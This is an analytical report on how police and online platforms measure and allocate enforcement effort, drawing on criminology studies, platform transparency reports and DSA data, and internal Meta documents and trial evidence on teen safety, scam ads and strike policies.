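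Misrecording is an example of Campbell's law. It differs from effort displacement, but the two may be connected. If an officer records a robbery as lost property, detectives are unlikely to spend much time on it. A platform would have the same problem if moderators filed threats as insults because their managers wanted to see fewer threats. CompStat also shows that replacing action counts with a measure of harm doesn't remove the pressure to distort the numbers. The department judged commanders by crime, which is much closer to what the public cares about than arrests are, and some commanders apparently responded by changing the records.

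### When minor arrests stop

If minor enforcement takes time away from serious cases, stopping it should free that time. A police slowdown in New York that began in December 2014 looked like a test of this. Officers who felt the mayor had sided with protesters against the police began to cut back on enforcement, and they cut back much more after a gunman murdered two colleagues. For about seven weeks, they issued roughly half as many criminal summonses as in the same weeks a year before. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of major crimes such as burglary and felony assault also fell, by about 6%. They concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes worse offences, although Sullivan told PsyPost that the study did not identify exactly what caused the decline.

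Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2024), in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?*, think the slowdown did not reduce major crime. In an earlier draft of the study, Chalfin and colleagues reran the analysis for 12 pairs of consecutive years. The fall in major crime during the slowdown was the largest of the 12 changes, but 6 of the other 11 were also statistically significant, with no slowdown in those years. Crime in one city evidently varies a good deal from one winter to the next. They also compared precincts. Summonses fell by 80% in some and by only 10% to 20% in others, yet major crime fell no more in the precincts that slowed down most. This is strong evidence against Sullivan and O'Keeffe's conclusion.

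Officers don't seem to have used the free time to go after serious criminals, which would have supported part of that conclusion. Arrests for major crimes fell by 20% during the slowdown, while the crimes themselves fell by 7%, so police made about 14% fewer arrests per major crime. The officers were withholding work in protest and had no reason to put the hours into something else.

Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst (2023), in *The Impact of Fear on Police Behavior and Public Safety*, used a much larger sample of 1,578 American police departments from 2000 to 2018. Officers were killed on duty in 82 of these departments, in 135 incidents. They compared arrests before and after each death with arrests in departments that had not lost an officer. Arrests fell by about 10% for one to two months, most likely because officers were afraid and avoided confrontations. The average affected city made 134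 fewer arrests, including 70 fewer for the lowest-level offences and 19 fewer for serious violent or property crimes.

Serious crime did not rise noticeably. Cho and colleagues can rule out, with 95% confidence, an increase of more than 3.6% in the month of the death. Frightened officers might also record fewer crimes, so the researchers collected emergency call records from 56 departments. The number of calls hardly changed either.

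Here too, the time that officers saved on minor arrests doesn't seem to have gone to serious cases, since arrests for serious crimes fell by about 8%. More likely, the arrests they didn't make would have prevented little serious crime, at least over a month or two. This suggests that a safety team could sometimes cut routine enforcement without much harm. But it doesn't show what the team would achieve by spending those hours on investigations, since the police didn't try that.

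In July 2001, police in the London borough of Lambeth cut back on minor enforcement to free up time for other work. Officers had complained that arresting people for cannabis left them too little time for street crime, hard drugs and emergency calls. For 13 months, they confiscated small amounts of the drug and gave a warning instead of making an arrest. *Crime and the Depenalization of Cannabis Possession* (Adda, McConnell and Rasul, 2014) compared Lambeth with the rest of London, using monthly police records from 1998 to 2006.

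In the long run, non-drug crime fell by 9.4% in Lambeth relative to the other boroughs, with significant falls in five of the seven types. The police also made arrests for a larger share of these crimes and cleared up more of them, as one would expect if officers had moved from cannabis to more serious offences. These changes outlasted the policy, perhaps because the Lambeth police never went back to pursuing cannabis as hard as before.

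This is the best evidence from policing that moving effort away from a minor, easily counted offence can reduce more serious harm. But it comes from one borough, and Adda and colleagues inferred the change in effort from arrests and clear-ups rather than from timesheets. The policy also had drawbacks. While it was in force, cannabis offences rose by about 29% more than in the rest of London, and it lowered house prices, especially where the drug trade was busiest. Adda and colleagues put the loss in property values at £200 million or more, which suggests that many people preferred the old policy despite the fall in other crime.

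### Do offenders just move somewhere else?

Part of the rise in Lambeth's cannabis offences probably came from people who travelled there to buy. This is crime displacement, caused here by one borough relaxing its enforcement. Adda and colleagues built a model of the London cannabis market to see what would happen if every borough adopted the policy. Buyers would then have no reason to travel, and the city could keep many of the benefits while avoiding some of the drawbacks.

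Hot-spot policing concentrates officers on the few streets or blocks where most crime happens. Researchers have looked hardest for crime displacement in studies of this approach, because criminals might simply move to nearby streets. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed experiments and similar studies that compared hot spots policed this way with others that had ordinary policing. Crime fell in 62 of the 78 tests it covered, according to the College of Policing's *Targeted approaches to crime and disorder reduction*. The college, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, says in a separate summary that solving a place's underlying problems appeared to work better than simply increasing patrols or arrests.

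In the studies that measured nearby crime, it did not generally go up. Braga and Weisburd (2020) note that the surrounding areas often improved too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where the extra patrols end, or they may rely on a particular corner that has customers and an escape route.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern nearby streets. They would not capture an offender who moved across town or switched from robbery to online fraud. They also provide little evidence about effort displacement, because comparing hot spots with each other doesn't show what the patrolling officers would otherwise have been doing.

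Moving is easier online, since a banned user can open an account elsewhere in minutes. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one for insulting fat people and one for racism. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the forums' members did next. More accounts than expected stopped using Reddit altogether. Those that stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The bans worked within Reddit without displacing the abuse, but Reddit's data could not show what the people who left were doing on other sites.

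*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities that did leave Reddit, setting up their own websites after it acted against them. One supported Donald Trump and the other was made up of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Posts, active users and newcomers all fell sharply, so most of the activity did not move. However, the Trump supporters who moved became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation.

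A smaller audience is a clear improvement if the damage comes from many people reading insults, but if it comes from a few people who may turn violent, a ban that shrinks the group and hardens its core could make things worse. Neither study shows what happens when groomers or fraudsters are banned. A forum loses much of its appeal when most of its members don't follow it to a new site, whereas a groomer needs only another app that children use.

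### From police forces to safety teams

The evidence on seizures and fines should apply best to companies where someone outside the safety team rewards higher numbers. A Florida sheriff who kept seized cars had a reason to favour drug cases even if he cared more about burglary. An executive whose regulator or board asks mainly about removals is in much the same position. This can happen without a formal quota.

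Investigators, like police officers, also decide a lot for themselves. Weisburst, in *Whose help is on the way?*, found that the outcome of an emergency call depends heavily on which officer responds. An arrest was 40% more likely when the officer's general inclination to make arrests was one standard deviation higher. Officers who made many arrests also made more low-level ones. If investigators at a platform vary as much, its mix of cases will partly depend on who is on the team, and a manager who promotes people with high case totals may change that mix unintentionally.

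Drug offences and grooming are both hidden crimes. A burglary victim usually calls the police, but people who buy or sell cocaine don't, so the number of recorded drug offences depends on how hard officers look. Similarly, a platform that cuts its investigations will probably record fewer grooming cases, which could make children appear safer.

The analogy with policing is weakest where software enforces the rules. If a drug arrest takes an officer four hours, 1,000 more arrests take 4,000 hours that officers could have spent on burglaries. A spam filter, however, can remove more posts without more staff time, so Benson's estimates of how much property crime results from more drug arrests don't apply to a platform's removals.

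Automated enforcement still takes staff time, because people have to build the filter, update it and deal with its mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in half a year. If staff spent five minutes on each, they would need about 33,000 hours, or more than 30 people working full time. So a company looking for effort displacement should start with the engineers and reviewers behind its automated systems.

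Companies can also measure things that the police can't. Police may not search a random sample of homes to find out how much crime they are missing, but platforms can check a random sample of content to estimate the prevalence of a harm. If a platform moved ten people from spam to investigations, it could find out within weeks whether users were seeing more spam. Its review software can also record how long staff spend on each case, which is the information that Goldstein and colleagues lacked. But sampling works badly for very rare harms, and encryption may hide private messages altogether.

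Crime displacement, however, is easier to detect in policing than on online platforms. Researchers who study hot spots can look up burglaries in the next street, but a platform that bans a groomer usually can't see whether he has opened an account with another company.

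## What do platforms' transparency reports show?

Meta, Google and TikTok regularly publish figures on the accounts, posts and ads they act on, partly by choice and partly because European law requires it. These transparency reports are the main public source of numbers about trust and safety work.

### A billion fake accounts and six networks

Meta told a British parliamentary committee that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its software found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Investigations produce much smaller numbers. In the first half of 2026, Meta disrupted six networks of accounts from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan whose operators worked together under false identities. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company removed about 9,000 accounts, pages and other assets run by a terrorist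 organisation that was trying to return to the platform.

Google blocked 8.3 billion bad ads in 2025, according to its *Transparency Center*. In the second half of that year, it removed 20.7 million YouTube videos and took 264,000 web addresses reported for child abuse material out of its search results. *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* shows that most of the channels Google closes are devoted to spam or adult sexual content, and that most of the comments it removes are spam.

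TikTok removed 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, about 0.4% of those published, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). For the first quarter, Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* gives the share of removed videos in several categories. The table converts these shares into numbers of videos, using the exact total that IT-Online reported, and adds an American figure from Hutchinson's *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (2026).

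| Company and period | What it acted on | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | Bad ads on all its products | 8.3 billion |
| Meta, last quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts on Facebook | About 1.1 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | Scam ads | Over 159 million |
| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | Fake accounts | 86.3 million |
| TikTok US, second quarter of 2026 | Spam accounts blocked at sign-up | Nearly 65 million |
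| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | Videos with sensitive or mature themes | 34.2 million |
| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | Videos of dangerous activities and challenges | 30.4 million |
| TikTok, second quarter of 2026 | Accounts of suspected under-13s | Over 26 million |
| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | Videos with body exposure or sexualised behaviour | 23.7 million |
| TikTok, first quarter of 2026 | Videos that broke safety and civility rules | 23.2 million |
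| YouTube, second half of 2025 | Videos in all categories | 20.7 million |
| Meta, 2025 | Accounts linked to scam centres | 10.9 million |
| Meta, November 2025 to January 2026 | Ads for apps that make fake nude images | Over 344,000 |
| Google, second half of 2025 | Search results reported for child abuse material | 264,000 |
| Meta, 2026 | Assets of one terrorist organisation | About 9,000 |
| Meta, first half of 2026 | Covert influence networks | 6 |

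Fake accounts, spam and ads have the largest totals, while terrorism and covert influence operations have the smallest. The rows cover different periods and count different things, since one network may contain hundreds of accounts, but the gaps are so wide that this hardly affects the comparison.

Harms with large totals can still be serious. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, and a scam ad can cost someone their savings. TikTok's video removals are more varied than its account removals. No video category in the table reaches a fifth of the total, although some categories may overlap.

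The categories can be too broad to show severity. A label like "safety and civility" could cover anything from an insult to a death threat. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that child sexual abuse material makes up a fraction of a percent of what YouTube removes, so a video counted as a child safety violation may show abuse or something much milder.

Action counts also change for reasons unrelated to effort. Meta's quarterly total for fake accounts was 1.4 billion in late 2024, 687 million in the spring of 2025 and 1.1 billion at the end of that year. TikTok's fell from 143.8 million to 86.3 million in a single quarter, according to the Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan*. These swings probably reflect changes in how many accounts spammers tried to open more than changes in the companies' effort. Software faults can also affect the counts. Meta's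 *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a fall in the company's actions against organised hate on Facebook to a bug.

### What a million removals cost

Software removed 183.3 million of the 188.3 million videos that TikTok took down in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about 5 million, or 2.6%. If moderators spent a minute on each of these and no time on the automated removals, the 5 million would take them about 83,000 hours and account for all the time they spent on removing videos.

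TikTok also restored 6.3 million videos after users appealed, more than human moderators had removed. If moderators handled those appeals, they may have spent more time correcting the software's mistakes than removing videos themselves.

Removing spam also takes engineers' time. Suppose five engineers each spend 2,000 hours in a year on a filter that removes 500 million spam posts. That is 10,000 hours in total, or 20 hours per million posts. At that rate, a 40-hour grooming investigation would take as much staff time as removing two million spam posts. If three investigators spent two months on a terrorist network, they would work about 1,000 hours, as much time as it takes to remove 50 million spam posts.

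The difference is even greater for additional work. If spammers doubled their output, the same filter could remove another 500 million posts for little more than the price of the extra computing, but a second terrorist network would probably take the investigators another two months.

### What the proactive rate leaves out

TikTok found 99.5% of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026 before anyone reported them. This proactive rate only covers violations that the company eventually found, so a high rate doesn't mean that few go undetected.

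Facebook's fake accounts show how misleading the proactive rate can be. Meta's rate for them was 99.9% in the last quarter of 2025, but in its report under a European code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users. Both figures can be right. Meta also acted on 59% more fake accounts than in the previous quarter, yet their estimated share of daily users rose from 4% to 5%.

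If a platform made it easier for children to report adults who frighten them, it would probably catch more groomers. But its proactive rate would fall, because users would have reported those cases, and its work would look worse by that measure. A company that wanted a high rate would do better to look for more spam.

### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence at least includes violations the company missed. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to world events.

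Whether users were better off depends on how harmful each view was. The prevalence of nudity fell by about 0.03 percentage points and that of violence rose by about 0.05, so total harm from the two rose unless an average view of nudity is more than 1.67 times as harmful as an average view of violence. Prevalence doesn't measure how harmful a view is. It also counts a view of a street fight and a view of an execution equally if both break the same rule.

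Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. Air quality regulators set separate limits for different pollutants because some are dangerous in much smaller amounts. Meta reports how prevalent each type of violating content is, but doesn't estimate how harmful each type is.

Meta justifies measuring prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content, by saying that content causes harm when people see it. This is reasonable for a gory video but not for a private message. Suppose people view 100 billion items a day on a platform, and 10,000 of those views are of messages from groomers to children. Meta publishes prevalence to the nearest hundredth of a percent, and a hundredth of a percent of this platform's views is 10 million. Views of grooming messages could rise a hundredfold, to 1 million,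 and still be too few to show up.

Measuring rare harms also takes staff away from other work. TSPA calls prevalence a "premium metric" because reviewers must carefully label a large sample of content but find few violations to act on. Separate figures for each language or week would require even larger samples. A company therefore needs less reviewer time to publish prevalence for nudity than for trafficking, whichever it considers worse.

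Changes in method can also alter the results. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after Meta improved the training of the reviewers who label its samples. Meta then said that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports, so part of the later fall in nudity on Facebook could be due to the change in measurement.

### Europe's record of every decision

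The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain each decision to restrict a user's content or account. They must also send a record of each decision to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Each record lists the decision under one of 17 categories. Three are catch-alls, and the others include violence, protection of minors and animal welfare. The records leave out the content itself for privacy reasons.

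In the largest recent audit, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630.27 million records that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Facebook supplied 184 million, and TikTok and Pinterest supplied 169 million each.

Most records give little idea of what the user did. Kaushal and colleagues estimated in *Automated Transparency* (2024) that over 99.8% of records cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The violations were not necessarily minor, since Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest file content under their own terms even when it also breaks the law. Only Snapchat systematically marks which of these decisions also involve illegal content, and it did so in 28.9% of cases. An earlier audit by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023),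 found that platforms seldom filled in the optional fields that would have given more detail.

Platforms may choose vague labels because they are the safest option, but the categories are also partly to blame. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all category for other breaches of a platform's terms has official subcategories for nudity, adult material and age restrictions. These overlap with categories such as protection of minors and online violence. A platform that removed a nude photograph posted for revenge could truthfully record it as an ordinary breach of its terms, and nobody reading the database could tell it from a harmless one.

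Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the 17 categories. The catch-all received 1,330 of the 6,225 labels, more than any category that names a harm. However, when one of the researchers checked 75 passages by hand, she agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels, so the overlap in the official list is much better evidence. The figures also come from the platforms' written rules, so they don't show how often platforms enforce each one.

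The DSA also requires platforms to publish summary reports, which have followed a common template since the second half of 2025. The reports should agree with the database because they cover the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
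|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Discrepancies this large can invalidate comparisons between companies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs reported in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X. The ratio in the database was still about 280 in late 2025. But X only submits its decisions about illegal content to the database. In the companies' own reports, TikTok took about 1.45 actions per user and X about 0.32, a ratio of 4.5, so most of the gap in the database comes from differences in what the companies submit.

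### Thousands of moderators, sorted by language

The DSA reports are unusual in giving staff numbers. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its March 2026 report and the next, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a 41% cut, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

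The reports break down these moderators by language but not by type of harm. Euronews (2024), for example, reports that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, but not how many people anywhere worked on grooming. A company that dismissed 2,000 spam reviewers would therefore report the same change as one that dismissed 2,000 child safety specialists.

The staff numbers do show how little of the work appears in action counts. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, so people were involved in about 6.1 million removals. If each of the 3,738 moderators worked 900 hours in that time, there were about 33 minutes of staff time for each of those 6.1 million removals. Moderators often have only seconds to decide on an item, so they must have spent most of their time on other work, such as appeals,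 training and reviewing content that they left up.

None of the three companies gives hours or spending by type of harm in these reports, and the DSA's template doesn't include them. The omission is partly a choice, since a company could at least publish the hours its moderators spend reviewing each category. Engineers' and investigators' time would be harder to divide, because one classifier may be used for several kinds of harm.

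### The measures that are missing

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the law requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who once worked on trust and safety at the design company Canva, distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics count what happened, such as removals and appeals. Evaluation metrics also require someone to judge whether the company's decisions were right. They include prevalence, precision (the share of removed content that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that the company caught).

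In one of Davy's examples, from late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, Meta might have become better at finding it, or its software might have started removing innocent pictures. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled, so mistakes probably explain part of the increase. It is impossible to say how much, because many people whose posts are removed never appeal.

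Davy compares this with the "dark figure" in crime statistics, meaning the crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists estimate it with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims. Platforms can sample their own content, which makes the lack of published results harder to excuse. For grooming, though, an anonymous survey of young users might reveal more than a sample of messages.

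The choice of metrics may show a preference for what is easy to count. When the European Commission consulted on the law in 2020, it gave companies a list of figures they might already be publishing, and the final requirements closely resembled that list. In 2019, a panel of experts had told Facebook to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it was already using them internally.

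In 2025, Meta began publishing its enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. It reported about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, which means that about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. This error rate is far lower mainly because it is a share of everything posted, including all the content that Meta took no action on.

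Under the DSA's new template, platforms also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52, so its software apparently caught only about half of the violations it was meant to detect. TikTok reported a recall of 0.938. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary users' content, alongside an accuracy of 98.9%.

YouTube's accuracy and recall figures are compatible. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and most content is harmless, so software can score well by leaving nearly everything alone. YouTube's numbers would fit a set of a million items in which about 10,800 break the rules and the software catches 16 of them, while correctly leaving the other 989,000 or so alone. Trujillo and colleagues doubt that the recall figure can be compared with those of other platforms, particularly because YouTube reported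 a recall of 0.9996 for ads. Concluding that YouTube misses nearly every violation would therefore be rash.

The template breaks these measures down by language, not by harm. Facebook's overall recall could therefore be the same whether its software caught 90% of spam and 5% of grooming or did equally well at both. Separate figures for each harm would be much more useful, but low recall for grooming still wouldn't prove neglect, because the company might be spending heavily on a problem that is very hard to solve.

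### Which claim can the reports test?

Transparency reports largely support the claim that most enforcement actions are against minor violations. Fake accounts, spam and bad ads far outnumber severe cases at the companies that publish comparable totals. Meta's child exploitation reports exceeded 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, but it acted on about 420 fake accounts for each one. These totals are weaker evidence about severity, because they don't separate fake accounts run by fraudsters who would have ruined people from bots that never contacted anyone.

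The reports don't give staffing or spending figures for each harm, so they can't show whether minor violations also take up most of the companies' time and money. The high rates of automation are a reason to doubt that staff hours are proportional to the number of violations.

The reports also can't normally show whether companies divide their effort badly. Meta provided a partial test in January 2025, when it focused its automated enforcement on severe violations and published prevalence figures from before and after the change. But prevalence can only show what happened to the harms that many people see.

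## What do internal documents and former staff say about priorities?

Transparency reports contain little information about effort, so the best evidence on it comes from inside the companies. Since 2025, lawsuits and leaks have exposed a lot of Meta's internal material. Most of it reached the public through lawyers and journalists who were building a case against the company, so it is better evidence of what certain managers knew and decided than of how Meta usually behaves.

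A company might neglect a severe harm because nobody measures it, because acting would reduce revenue, or because staff are afraid of banning innocent people. If poor measurement is the cause, the company should act once it has a good estimate of the harm. If it is protecting revenue, it will hold back even with a good estimate, and it will be more lenient with customers who pay more. If it is afraid of wrongful bans, it should demand strong evidence before banning anyone, whether or not they pay.

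### What teenagers told Instagram

In July 2021, an internal Meta survey found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an opinion piece in After Babel, quotes the result from a court filing. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who had worked with Instagram as a consultant, described these findings to the US Senate in 2023.

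The same problem would look negligible if measured by prevalence. Suppose each teenager sees 300 items a day, or 2,100 a week, and 13% of teenagers receive one unwanted advance in that week. Even if the company counted private messages, the advances would make up only 0.006% of what teenagers saw, or about 1 item in 16,000. Both figures would be correct, but 0.006% sounds much less urgent than one in eight teenagers.

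The survey can't show how severe the advances were. Some may have come from classmates and broken no rule. But it captured experiences that children never reported, and there are probably a great many of those. Béjar testified that only 1% of people who have a bad experience on Instagram finish reporting it, according to *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms.

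Better measurement did not always lead to action. In 2019, Meta's researchers recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default. The growth team later estimated that Meta would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year as a result. Meta also estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. That is about 1,300 in the first year for every teenager lost. Managers shelved the plan anyway, according to After Babel. In 2021, Meta made accounts private by default for new users under 16, and in 2024 it launched accounts for teenagers that are private by default.

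This case fits the revenue explanation much better than the measurement one, because managers had figures for both the harm and the lost growth. However, "unwanted interactions" covers everything from an annoying message to grooming, so the estimate doesn't measure how much severe harm the delay caused.

### Fifteen billion scam ads a day

In late 2024, Meta staff also estimated that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the year's revenue. Reuters reported this in a series from late 2025, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads.

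A 2022 document shows that Meta then rated scam ads as a "low severity" problem that gave users a bad experience. Managers told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because these upset advertisers. Victims of other frauds could also lose their savings, so this was a poor way to rate severity.

Meta only banned an advertiser if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. To see what that implies, suppose that leaving a fraudster alone does H units of harm and banning an honest advertiser does W. A ban is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud is higher than

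W / (W + H)

This comes to 95% if W is 19 times H. An honest shop can suffer badly from losing its account, but probably not 19 times as badly as a fraudster's victims. The threshold is easier to understand if Meta also counted the fraudster's payments as a loss. If these are worth R, the formula becomes

W / (W + H − R)

If H and W are both 1, the threshold is 50% when R is 0 and 95% when R is 0.95. A company could therefore set a 95% threshold either because it is extremely afraid of wrongful bans or because it is concerned about its revenue.

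Meta's strike rules are a little more revealing. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some of its biggest spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation, since a company that runs 60 times as many ads will attract about 60 times as many mistaken flags. But Meta could have allowed for this by using the share of each advertiser's ads that its systems flagged.

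Other documents mention money. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in six months. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, so the team could have blocked less than 4% of those ads by value. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. In May 2025, an employee asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies behind a large group of rule-breaking accounts. A colleague replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high".

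Meta's enforcement in China also offers a rough test of what extra effort can achieve. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. A change of 10 percentage points is worth about $1.8 billion on annual Chinese revenue of $18.4 billion. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. The loss of the team may not explain the whole rebound, because Meta had also resumed accepting new Chinese ad agencies.

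The team clearly reduced banned advertising, but Meta may still have had a good reason to end its work. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta was focusing its resources on the highest-risk harms worldwide. If the staff moved to work on more severe abuse, the change could have prevented more harm than it caused, but Reuters did not report where they went.

The measurement explanation fits what Meta did in Japan. Staff learned that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its public library of ads. Staff then worked out which celebrity names and keywords people used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals protected some users, but they directed effort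 to the scams that regulators were likely to see, which were not necessarily the most damaging.

Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. After staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profits there, the company hurried to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96%, although the ministry had also taken other measures. However, Meta's systems contributed to crime displacement by showing some of the ads blocked in Taiwan more often in other countries, and staff acknowledged that the harm would move with them.

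### Seventeen strikes

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, testified that Meta had a "17x" strike policy for accounts involved in the "trafficking of humans for sex". Under this policy, Meta suspended an account only at its 17th violation for prostitution and sexual solicitation. She said this was a very high threshold by industry standards.

*Meta's failure to prevent child sexual exploitation 'systemic,' expert testifies* (Yuan, 2026) describes an internal document that applied the threshold to prostitution and sexual solicitation, so many of the accounts may have belonged to adults advertising their own services rather than to traffickers. But a moderator who sees such an ad often can't tell who controls the account, so a lenient rule for solicitation would protect traffickers too.

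Fear of wrongful bans can hardly explain a limit as high as 17 strikes. Even if half of all strikes were mistakes, the chance that 17 independent strikes were all wrong would be 1 in 131,072. The errors would not be independent, since software that mistakes a massage therapist's ad for solicitation will probably do so again. But with enough human reviewers, the company could catch such repeated errors long before the 17th strike.

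A shortage of staff seems more likely. An internal document quoted in the school districts' brief called the area "severely under-resourced" given Meta's liability under American sex trafficking law. This is unusually direct evidence about Meta's effort in the area, although it doesn't include staff numbers.

Jayakumar also found that Instagram's reporting menu had options for spam, intellectual property and the promotion of firearms, but none for child sexual abuse material. When she raised this, colleagues told her that an option would be too much work to build and that Meta would then have to review the reports. She testified that adding it would have been fairly easy, although reviewing the reports would have taken significant work. This fits the measurement explanation, because users' complaints about child abuse, unlike those about spam, had no category of their own. But their reply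 suggests that some colleagues also wanted to avoid creating work that Meta would have to staff.

Meta didn't always work on the problems it had counted, either. In 2020 and 2021, it had a backlog of 450,000 to 2.7 million accounts that it suspected belonged to children under 13. Jayakumar testified that Meta had assigned nobody to clear it.

### The New Mexico trial

Some of the same evidence came before a jury in 2026, when New Mexico took Meta to trial over child safety. Brian Levine, a computer scientist testifying for the state, took the jury through an internal report from 2018 (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). In it, Meta staff wrote that inappropriate contact between adults and children was hard to police on Instagram because the company didn't collect users' ages and reviewed few private messages. The report is among the best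 evidence that Meta did less about a grave harm because the harm was hard to detect.

Levine blamed growth and profit. He said that the available protections, such as private accounts for teenagers, did not require advanced computer science. In a 2020 document, Meta estimated that 500,000 underage Instagram accounts a day were involved in inappropriate interactions in English-speaking markets alone. The company could therefore estimate the harm even if it couldn't identify every offender, and making accounts private doesn't require identifying offenders.

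A large number of reports doesn't mean that they are useful. Meta's lawyer pointed out that the company had sent NCMEC millions of reports in 2019, while Apple had sent 205. But Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's exploited children division, testified that Meta kept reporting viral images and memes, and that its reports on hacked accounts led police to the original owners. At one point, about two-thirds of the American police units that specialise in child exploitation were refusing Meta's tips. McNulty added that the reports had recently improved.

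According to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026), Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, blamed federal reporting law for the large volume of CSAM reports. If Sinha is right, the threat of penalties is enough to explain the volume, without revenue or a preference for high counts as a motive.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case. The judge also told Meta to improve how it reviews and responds to reports of child sexual abuse, the Associated Press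 reported in *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

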